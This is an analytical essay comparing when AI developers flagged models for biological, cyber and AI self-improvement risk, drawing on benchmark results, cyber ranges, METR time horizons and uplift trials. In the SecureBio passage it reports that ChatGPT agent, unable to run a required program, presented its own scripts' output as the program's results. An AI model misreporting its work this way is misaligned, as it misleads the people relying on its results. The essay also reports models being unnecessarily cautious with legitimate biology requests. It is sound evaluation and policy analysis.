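Security researchers also publish a great deal, including descriptions of software flaws, manuals for hacking tools and explanations of past attacks. If the amount of available text explained the order of the flags, we would expect models in 2025 to have had much less knowledge of cyber attacks than of biology.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cyber and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists mapped the steps of an attack in each field, then wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need, leaving out the most sensitive information. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The cyber questions range from gathering information about a target to what an attacker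 does after breaking in. Li and colleagues intended the test mainly to rule danger out. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack.

xAI has published scores in all three subjects for several of its models.

| Model | Reported | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
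| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 87% | 84% | 84% |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90% | 85% | 90% |

The biology score was slightly ahead of the cyber score in 2025, and the two were level by August 2026. Both scores come from a single developer, xAI, and the biology questions may be easier or harder than the cyber ones. xAI gives no human score for cyber that would help compare their difficulty. Still, a gap of at most eight points is a weak explanation for why OpenAI flagged biology so much earlier than cyber.

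Grok 4's practical results were much less even. xAI also tested it on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that require software tools, and it solved 43% of them. Outside testers found that it was still worse than a human professional at carrying out an attack from beginning to end. Grok 4.1 scored five points higher on cyber knowledge but slipped to 39% on CyBench. That drop is only one or two exercises, but there is no sign that the additional knowledge made the model better at hacking.

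Part of the reason may be that cyber attackers lack new attacks, which take a lot of skilled work that a model can't supply just by answering questions. Li and colleagues note that finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing software to exploit it takes great skill and sometimes years. Once someone has packaged the result into a tool, many other people can use it, so a beginner can carry out some existing attacks without understanding them in depth.

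xAI treated the two risks differently for much this reason. In August 2025, xAI called Grok 4's biological abilities its area of highest concern, and it added filters for biological and chemical weapons to all its products. For cyber, it considered the model's ordinary refusals sufficient, because current models were still much weaker than professionals at complete attacks. Grok 4 had nearly as much textbook knowledge of hacking as of biology, but xAI thought that this knowledge was more dangerous in biology.

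The amount of available text is an even weaker explanation for why OpenAI had not flagged any model for AI self-improvement by July 2026. Machine learning researchers publish a great many papers, often with code, and models train on both. But OpenAI's threshold concerns the ability to do a research engineer's work, and a model could know the whole literature and still lack that ability.

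## Did cyber and autonomy flags wait for models that could carry out long tasks?

OpenAI may have flagged biology before cyber because a model can know a field well and still be unable to finish a long task in it. In the biological case that developers worry about most, a person does the long work and the model gives advice. OpenAI's cyber and self-improvement thresholds mostly concern work that the model does itself. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the upper cyber threshold, it explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step."

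If this explanation is right, models in 2025 should have done well on advice and short exercises in all three fields, and badly on long tasks in all three. OpenAI's cyber flag should have come when its models got better at long tasks.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the model has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of finishing the task. If a person checks the work and catches three of every four errors in time to fix them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 1.25% per step, and the chance of success rises to 0.9875³⁰, or about 69%. These are assumed numbers, not measurements of any model.

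| Steps in the task | Model alone | Person catches three of four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% |
| 30 | 21% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 28% |

On longer tasks, a larger share of successes depends on the person. Small gains in reliability also matter much more. Raising the model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% would add only four percentage points to its score on one-step exercises, but it would raise its chance of finishing 30 steps alone from 21% to 74%.

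In practice, errors are not independent. A model may fail at the same difficult step every time and complete the other 29 easily. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs a model six times on each task, so if GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every attempt, it would have failed all six on only about one task in 64.

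The illustration also leaves out models that notice their own mistakes and recover, which would improve the figures for a model working alone. It may also overestimate how much the person helps. A beginner who caught only one error in four would raise the chance of success on 30 steps from 21% to only 32%, and would probably add some mistakes.

### OpenAI's cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag exercise usually tests one or two hacking skills. OpenAI tests whole attacks with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model gets a goal and has to make a plan, find several weaknesses and combine them.

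In July 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini on Online Retailer, a cyber range that imitates the network of a small online shop. It ran the test 30 times in each of three settings. No model completed the attack when given only the goal and basic access, or when also given a rough plan, but all three did so with high accuracy when given part of the code for a solution.

These failures fit the argument, but they don't look like small, random errors adding up. A model with a 21% chance of success on each attempt would have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing 30 times in a row. OpenAI found that the models could locate some of the servers but seldom got further without help. With the rough plan they got further, but still fell well short of the goal. They evidently lacked some ability that a plan could not replace. ChatGPT agent also failed a much smaller scenario with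 two machines, so the length of the attack can't have been the only problem.

This changed within a few months. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, could complete Online Retailer. OpenAI did not rate it High, because it had not passed all three of the company's main cyber tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

By February 2026, OpenAI had expanded the set to 15 scenarios. It gave each model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted a single success as a pass. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios (80%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight (53%). The two models did equally well on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. The new model had improved at complete attacks but not at isolated exercises, as one would expect if it had become slightly more reliable at each step.

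In one of the new successes, the route through the network was fairly simple, but the model had to work over an unreliable connection, with a lot of guessing, checking and waiting. Knowing more about security would not have been enough to get through this scenario. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen do so reliably, and the company took this as a sign of better long-horizon control and recovery.

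But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine scenarios, one more than its successor, so GPT-5.3-Codex beat the best earlier model by only three. Passing a scenario required just one success in 16 attempts, so a score of 80% does not mean that the model could carry out an attack four times out of five. OpenAI acknowledged that its ranges are easier than real, well-defended networks, which contain more distractions and have people and software watching for intruders.

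### A test that GPT-5.3-Codex failed completely

Irregular, a security company that tests frontier AI models, also examined GPT-5.3-Codex and published the results in *Model Evaluation*. It used short exercises and CyScenarioBench, a test in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, keep to realistic constraints and recover when something unexpected happens. The model could take up to 1,000 actions per run.

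GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. It often started well, for example by identifying a plausible way in, but it could not reason coherently across stages or adapt when an early assumption was wrong.

It did much better on Irregular's short exercises. The table gives these results next to OpenAI's.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: complete attacks in cyber ranges | 53% | 80% |
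| OpenAI: finding and exploiting flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular: short network attack exercises | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

Irregular concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was materially similar to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that scored at least as well as both Codex models on all three sets of short exercises. OpenAI, however, had seen a clear improvement. Irregular ran the older models with different agent software, the program that lets a model use tools, so its comparison is not exact. CyScenarioBench may also have been too hard to show an improvement that OpenAI's easier ranges could detect.

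OpenAI raised its cyber flag without confirming that a model could reliably carry out long attacks, once a model did well enough on some long tasks that the company could no longer rule out this ability. The weaker claim that OpenAI waited for some success on long tasks still holds, since none of the models it tested in July 2025 had completed any of its range scenarios alone.

### Advice and independent work in biology

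ChatGPT agent was much better at giving biological advice than at doing biological tasks by itself. Seven biosecurity experts tested it for OpenAI. It performed on average about as well as an expert in the subject when they asked it to find information about protocols, troubleshoot experiments or answer specialist questions. It did worse on agentic tasks, where it had to operate software or complete a series of actions. OpenAI thought incomplete responses and technical glitches might be partly responsible.

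SecureBio's testers saw a similar difference. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a short design task that required some coding. In another test, it could not install or run the specialised biological design program it had to use, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as results from the program. An experienced scientist might catch this, but a model working alone would carry the false results into the next step.

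OpenAI flagged the system for biology despite these weaknesses, in the same month that the system failed both cyber ranges. This is some of the best evidence for the argument because it comes from one company's assessment of one system. The system gave expert-level advice but could not yet be trusted with long tasks, and OpenAI flagged it only in the area where advice was enough.

### Tests of AI research

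AI research tasks showed a similar contrast. By July 2025, OpenAI's models had done so well on 18 coding questions from its research engineer interviews that the questions were no longer useful as a test. On 97 multiple-choice questions from the same source, every model since o1 had scored about the same. PaperBench was a much longer task that required a model to reproduce published AI research from scratch, including the code and experiments. ChatGPT agent did about as well on it as o3, and web access did not help, even though the original code was online.

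Google DeepMind tested Deep Think on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that take a person several hours. It used five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that required internet access. Google DeepMind reported an average score of 0.96, where 1 corresponds to a carefully prepared human solution, but this figure combines many attempts under a total time budget of 32 hours. Deep Think still did worse than human experts overall and stayed below Google DeepMind's alert threshold. The company added that real research is harder, because the designers of RE-Bench had limited how much background a newcomer would need to learn.

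OpenAI-Proof Q&A is closer to the work of an experienced researcher. It consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in a model's performance. The model gets the code and records from the time and has one attempt to find the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than GPT-5.2-Codex. On a separate test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's staff, it did about as well as earlier models. OpenAI concluded that it could rule out a High rating for the model in self-improvement.

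This is a problem for the argument, because if the ability to carry out long tasks were a single general skill, the model that improved so much on the cyber ranges should also have improved at research. Perhaps it had become better at persisting with tasks that have a clear goal, while OpenAI-Proof Q&A depends more on having the right idea about what went wrong. If so, the ability to carry out long tasks may explain when the cyber flag came, but not fully explain why there was no self-improvement flag.

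### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the most widely used measure of how well models handle long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do rather than how long it can run.

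tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, lists METR's horizons for o3 and Claude Opus 4, and METR itself gives the figure for GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives those for two later models.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Rough chance of completing an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 80 minutes | 2% |
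| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 63% |

The last column assumes, like the illustration above, that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, so a task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success. These figures are not METR's, and its fitted curves would give somewhat different ones. Still, the change is large. When Anthropic and OpenAI raised their first biological flags, the best models would almost always have failed at a task that takes a professional a full working day. By the time OpenAI raised its cyber flag, the best models could probably do many such tasks.

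The later figures are much less certain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put its chance of completing an eight-hour task between about 35% and 92%. One reason is that METR had few long tasks, even after it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. Only 31 of the 228 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

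The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. A rise in a model's time horizon within that range is therefore weak evidence of greater ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with length, and all the models in the table already had time horizons longer than that.

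According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon more than twice as long. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If models had only needed to carry out long tasks to reach the self-improvement threshold, one might have expected a flag by July 2026.

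OpenAI had not raised such a flag for two likely reasons. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, while a lot of research requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

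The other reason is that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. METR compares its human professionals to new employees or freelancers, who know little about the project, and someone who already knew the code would finish many of the tasks sooner. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is about how valuable a model is to OpenAI's own researchers, so the shorter horizons are probably more relevant.

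### Biological help can take months too

Biology differs less from the other fields than the argument suggests, because a biological project is also a long series of steps in which one error can ruin the result. The experts Anthropic consulted were mainly concerned about repeated help with long processes, which often fail and tend to have bottleneck steps. OpenAI's analysis of the biological threat similarly concluded that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months.

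The usual explanation is that a biological project is long, but a person keeps track of it. They remember the plan, see what happened in the laboratory and come back with a new question. The model only has to deal with one problem at a time, which is much easier than keeping track of an entire cyber attack.

That answer assumes the person can tell good advice from bad. Outside testers who examined Deep Think for Google DeepMind found that some of its answers contained inaccuracies only an expert would notice. A beginner whose experiment failed would know that something had gone wrong, but perhaps not what. Catching three of four errors, as in the illustration, seems realistic for a trained scientist but optimistic for a beginner. A model might have to be quite reliable by itself to get a beginner through the whole process.

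When Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 for biological risk, it compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4, which it released without ASL-3 protections. It listed Opus 4's better use of tools and agentic workflows among the CBRN-related differences between the two. The ability to carry out long tasks was therefore part of the case for a biological flag too, though Anthropic did not say how much it mattered.

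### A cyber threshold can also be about helping people

A developer can define cyber risk without requiring that a model work independently. Google's early cyber alert concerned how much a model could help a human attacker, and the company reasoned that automating even some of the necessary skills could save an attacker resources. On the capture-the-flag exercises for Google's separate autonomy threshold, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. Google DeepMind found that the model had not reached that threshold.

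This counts against the idea that models had to be able to carry out long tasks before they were flagged for cyber risk as such. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that in any field models approach thresholds for helping people (uplift) sooner than thresholds for working alone (autonomy). Google's results are a useful comparison because the company applied both kinds of threshold to the same models, but they are only one case, and an alert for uplift might be easier to set off than one for autonomy.

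Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex supports the same conclusion. The model failed every long scenario, but Irregular thought it would give a notable boost to moderately skilled attackers and help highly skilled ones with narrow, well-defined tasks. Irregular said the same of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, neither of which OpenAI had flagged for cyber. If OpenAI had based its cyber threshold, like its biological one, on how much a model helps a person with limited skills, it might have had reason to raise the flag at least one model earlier.

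## Were developers more cautious about biology?

Developers may also have flagged biology first because they were more cautious about it. They might have set the biological threshold at a lower level of ability, or they might have required less evidence that a model had reached it.

### Was the biological threshold lower?

OpenAI's High threshold is probably easier for a model to reach in biology than in cyber, since giving a novice good advice can be enough in biology. This does not necessarily mean OpenAI was more cautious about biology. OpenAI defines severe harm the same way in every area, and a model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. If advice alone could lead to thousands of deaths in biology, while comparable damage in cyber would take an automated attack, the same standard produces a lower threshold for biology.

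Anthropic's bars for cyber and CBRN risk look more alike. The company had no formal cyber threshold, but its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 informally uses the ASL-3 label for cyber abilities that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones work on a larger scale. Anthropic's CBRN threshold also concerns significant help to people with basic training. Even OpenAI did not always describe its cyber threshold in terms of automation. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) says that a model could reach High by meaningfully assisting with complex, stealthy intrusions.

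There is therefore little evidence that developers deliberately set a lower threshold for biology than for cyber or autonomy, but there is better evidence that they acted on weaker proof in biology.

### Why Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4

Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model lacks an ability, and rule-in tests, where a high score shows that the model has it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually require trials with people. Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests, so Opus 4 could avoid a flag only by scoring low enough on them.

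The company also ran a trial that gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
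| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic flagged the model anyway because the result was too close to the limit.

This was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the Opus 4 and the internet-only averages. If the internet-only group's true average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8 times.

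Other results were more worrying. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as a sign of it. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's experts also thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, although it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

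Caution about biology did not lead Anthropic to flag every model whose test results left the risk open. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the same two tasks, so neither result ruled out the danger. Anthropic still released it without ASL-3 protections because its overall improvement was modest.

Anthropic was similarly strict about AI research, but the evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold was much clearer than for biology. A score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and Opus 4 scored 0.355, lower than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. None of the four researchers who tried Opus 4 on their own work thought it could fully replace a junior colleague.

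Anthropic seems to have applied the opposite burden of proof to cyber. Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 public hacking exercises and two of four network challenges, a type that no earlier Claude model had solved without assistance. Anthropic concluded that its new models did "not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities" in cyber. That is a weaker conclusion than ruling such capabilities out, as the company required for biology. Anthropic may not have intended this difference in wording, but it had no formal cyber threshold and so was not obliged to rule anything out.

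### Why OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that recent improvements in its models might each look minor but could together bring a model past the threshold.

This reasoning avoids a problem. A company that compares each model only with the one before may never flag a risk if no single step seems large enough to matter. But the reasoning doesn't show which step is decisive, so the timing depends heavily on judgement.

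Some of the results suggested lower risk. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert at troubleshooting common laboratory protocols. OpenAI also hired contractors with backgrounds in science and technology, but not biology, to take two one-hour quizzes about producing harmful biological agents. They could use ChatGPT agent for one quiz and only search engines and other ordinary resources for the other. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had a large effect on scores, which averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other.

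However, the contractors used a version of the product with safeguards, so the quizzes mainly tested those safeguards and are weak evidence of what the model could do without them. OpenAI's system card includes no comparable novice trial of a version without safeguards, so the company had less direct evidence of uplift than Anthropic did.

OpenAI had explained its general attitude a month earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It wrote that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. It considered it unacceptable to wait and see whether an attack happened before deciding what safeguards were sufficient.

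### Why OpenAI's earlier models got no cyber flag

Officially, OpenAI decides whether to flag a model the same way in every area, by combining preset test scores with an overall judgement. In practice, its rule for cyber was more demanding. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced, exploitable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection. It used one main test for each skill, so a model that failed any of them seemed to lack something a serious attacker would need.

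GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench. It scored three percentage points below GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed. OpenAI used 34 challenges from the test, so if CVE-Bench decided the matter, about one challenge separated the unflagged model from the flagged one. However, OpenAI did not publish the pass mark, and it may have had other evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was inconsistent.

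| Model | Area | How the developer decided | Evidence against a flag | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Biology | Flag if testing cannot rule out the danger | Uplift of 2.53 times, under the limit of 2.8 | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology | Flag if small gains may together have reached the threshold | Below the median expert on common protocols | Yes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Cyber | Consider a flag only if the model passes all three main tests | Not consistent enough | No |
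| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Consider a flag only if the model passes all three main tests | Completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios | Yes |

OpenAI published no similar list of biological tests that a model had to pass before being flagged. One weak result could keep a model below High in cyber, but a below-expert score did not prevent a High rating in biology. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI acted on weaker proof in biology.

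### When it makes sense to be more cautious

A developer can rationally act on weaker evidence in one area than in another. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. The developer should flag the model when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how this works.

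| Area | L | C | Flag when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Cyber | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous in biology and a 5% chance that it is dangerous in cyber. In biology, the expected loss is 5 and the safeguards cost 1, so the developer should raise a flag. In cyber, the expected loss is 2.5 and the safeguards cost 5, so it should not. The developer is following the same rule in both areas, raising a flag when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the safeguards, even though it looks more cautious about biology.

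Cost matters more than severity in this example. Halving L would by itself raise the flagging point from 1% to 2%, while making the safeguards five times as expensive would raise it to 5%.

L includes only the losses that safeguards would prevent. It is smaller if attackers can easily get around the safeguards or use another company's unprotected model instead. Under OpenAI's policy, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change and that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

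Anthropic and OpenAI explained their flags in words, without publishing estimates of p, L and C. But they gave reasons for thinking that biological attacks would be worse and cyber safeguards more burdensome.

### How much worse could a biological attack be?

Anthropic argues that a virus could spread far beyond the original target, whereas most weapons have more local effects. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, makes a similar argument in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that most other terrorist attacks might kill 10 or 100 people, while COVID had killed millions. He also said that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out a risk like this.

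Anthropic puts the direct cost of cyber attacks at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. If we value a human life at $10 million, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, or 10 to 100 times as much as a year of cyber attacks.

This comparison leaves out how likely the attacks are. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so a model that made them slightly more effective would almost certainly do damage. But a bioterrorist might never use a model that could help with an attack. Anthropic itself classes AI-assisted biological attacks as low-probability, high-impact events. The worst biological outcome is worse, but that does not prove that the expected loss is greater.

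A severe outcome doesn't always lead to a flag either. Nuclear weapons could also kill millions, but OpenAI moved nuclear risk to its research list in April 2025. It reasoned that building one takes classified expertise, special equipment and fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. In biology, the outcome could also be catastrophic, but Anthropic thought the barriers were falling.

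### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic designed its biological filters to affect few people. According to Anthropic, the filters initially covered only biological weapons, raised computing costs moderately, and blocked some harmless requests on a narrow range of topics. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was trying to block help only with the most dangerous biological weapons, such as those that might cause a pandemic. Kaplan also said that Anthropic did not want its safeguards to affect customers.

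Cyber safeguards are harder to make this narrow because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Security teams break into their own systems to test them, search software for flaws and take malware apart to see how it works. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that no system could guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

*OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) describes how OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it flagged for cyber risk. Paying ChatGPT users could still write and debug software with the model, but OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own products. People who often used the model for high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep access to its advanced abilities, and OpenAI could send some risky requests to a weaker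 model.

Restricting a model can also make software less secure, because defenders without access will find and fix fewer previously unknown bugs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find such bugs before the release and planned to disclose them responsibly. By June 2026, OpenAI was expanding access to its security tools and had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was somewhat better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at reproducing known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

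OpenAI's tests of the monitors it uses to look for dangerous requests and answers suggest that harmless work is harder to separate from dangerous work in cyber than in biology. On a set of difficult examples, 65% of what the biology monitor flagged was in a category that OpenAI wanted to block. For the cyber monitor, the figure was 37% for users' requests and 24% for the model's answers. OpenAI tested the two monitors on different examples, and because it chose hard ones, the error rates in ordinary use may be much lower.

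Some biological safeguards are broad, though. OpenAI trains its models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions and troubleshooting advice from the general public, even when the request may be legitimate. This could affect a student with a failed experiment as well as a terrorist. Biologists testing ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed unnecessarily cautious. The argument that biological safeguards do little to hinder legitimate users is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

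Cyber restrictions probably still cost more in total, because far more people write and maintain software than work with viruses. They may also cost the developer more. AI companies compete especially hard on coding, so restricting a coding model could send customers to a rival. A company may include those lost sales in C even though they are not a loss to society, in which case the rule would help explain the company's decision but would not justify it.

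### How much of the delay can caution explain?

OpenAI's first cyber flag was precautionary too, so the company was willing to act on doubt in cyber as well as biology. We therefore need to explain why serious doubt arose almost seven months earlier in biology.

Test results are one reason the models were flagged for biological risk first. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent failed both of OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks. Even a very cautious developer could treat this as good evidence that the model could not automate a whole attack. Its results on biology tests were mixed, with no equally clear failure.

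By November, the cyber results were much less reassuring. OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The newer model could also complete the simulated attack on an online shop. In December, the company said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cyber, but it still did not flag GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.2-Codex.

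In biology, OpenAI added up gains and did not treat one weak result as decisive. If it had reasoned the same way about cyber, it might have flagged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the gap between the biological and cyber flags would have been about four months. By this rough estimate, extra caution about biology explains at most the last three months of the delay. The first four are easier to explain by the models' failures to carry out complete attacks.

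Caution does not explain well why OpenAI did not flag its models for self-improvement. A High rating in that area requires only strong security controls, which OpenAI already needed because it treated its models as High in biology. A flag would have required almost no additional safeguards, so under the expected-loss rule even slight doubt should have led to one. OpenAI instead concluded that it could rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. Perhaps it was very confident in its tests. A flag might also have had other drawbacks, such as alarming the public, or OpenAI may not weigh these decisions as the rule suggests.

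### Were the biological flags too early or too late?

Anthropic itself sets out much of the case that biological flags were premature. Its eight-person laboratory trial in 2024 found no evidence that people with access to Claude did better than those with only the internet. An outside experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic's own staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

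These results cast doubt on whether earlier models were dangerous, but they are weak evidence about Opus 4, because both studies used older models and the laboratory trial covered only fairly basic protocols. The newer planning trial found a large improvement. A sceptic could reply that a better plan is far from a working weapon, and Anthropic agrees that written plans are an imperfect stand-in for a real attack.

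In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nuclear and biological security organisation, praised OpenAI for flagging ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence. It called this approach essential for emerging technologies.

Others thought OpenAI had waited too long. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025), a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argued that the company had not ruled out dangerous biological abilities in its earlier models. According to the post, OpenAI never explained why it thought o3, which outscored most expert virologists when it came out in April, would not meaningfully help a novice. In June, OpenAI still placed o3 below High. *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), published by Axios, reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that some of o3's successors would probably reach that level. If the post is right, the first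 biological flag should have come about three months earlier, and OpenAI was cautious about biology only compared with cyber.

The same critic also questioned OpenAI's decision not to flag ChatGPT agent for cyber risk. He or she doubted that the company had brought out the model's full abilities, and thought it unclear what test results would have worried OpenAI. The model's failure to complete a simulated attack is still decent evidence that it was below the threshold. But OpenAI did not set out its three-test rule until February 2026, so outsiders could not check in July 2025 how much proof it required.

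## Was biological ability easier to measure, or only harder to rule out?

Developers might have flagged biological risk first because they had better tests for it and so noticed dangerous ability there sooner. A lack of good tests can also lead to early flags, because a developer that acts on precaution has to flag any model it cannot show to be safe. If nobody can convincingly show that a model is biologically safe, biological flags will come early whether or not the models are dangerous.

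### What makes an ability easy to measure

Biology tests are not clearly cheaper to score than other tests. A computer can check whether a model found the hidden text in a capture-the-flag exercise as easily as it can mark a multiple-choice question about virology. The expensive part is writing good questions. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench, a collection that includes ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, cost $2.9 million.

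OpenAI had better human baselines for biology than for cybersecurity. When it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it could compare the model's answers to biology troubleshooting questions with working scientists' answers. For its capture-the-flag exercises, it relied on an in-house expert to judge whether each one required high-school, college or professional skill. This made it easier for OpenAI to say that a model had outscored virologists than hackers.

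A more important difference is how close a test can come to the outcome developers fear. A company can let a model attack a simulated network and steal simulated data without harming anyone. But no company can let a model help an untrained person make a real biological weapon, so testers have to use written questions, separate pieces of the process or harmless stand-ins. OODA Loop's *All it will take is one screw-up*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives this as a reason biological risk is harder to test than cyber risk. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that biological data are uncertain, that conditions vary from place to place, and that tacit knowledge makes it hard to measure how much a model helps.

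AI research may be the easiest of the three to test realistically. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold concerns the work of its own research engineers, so the company can give a model some of that work.

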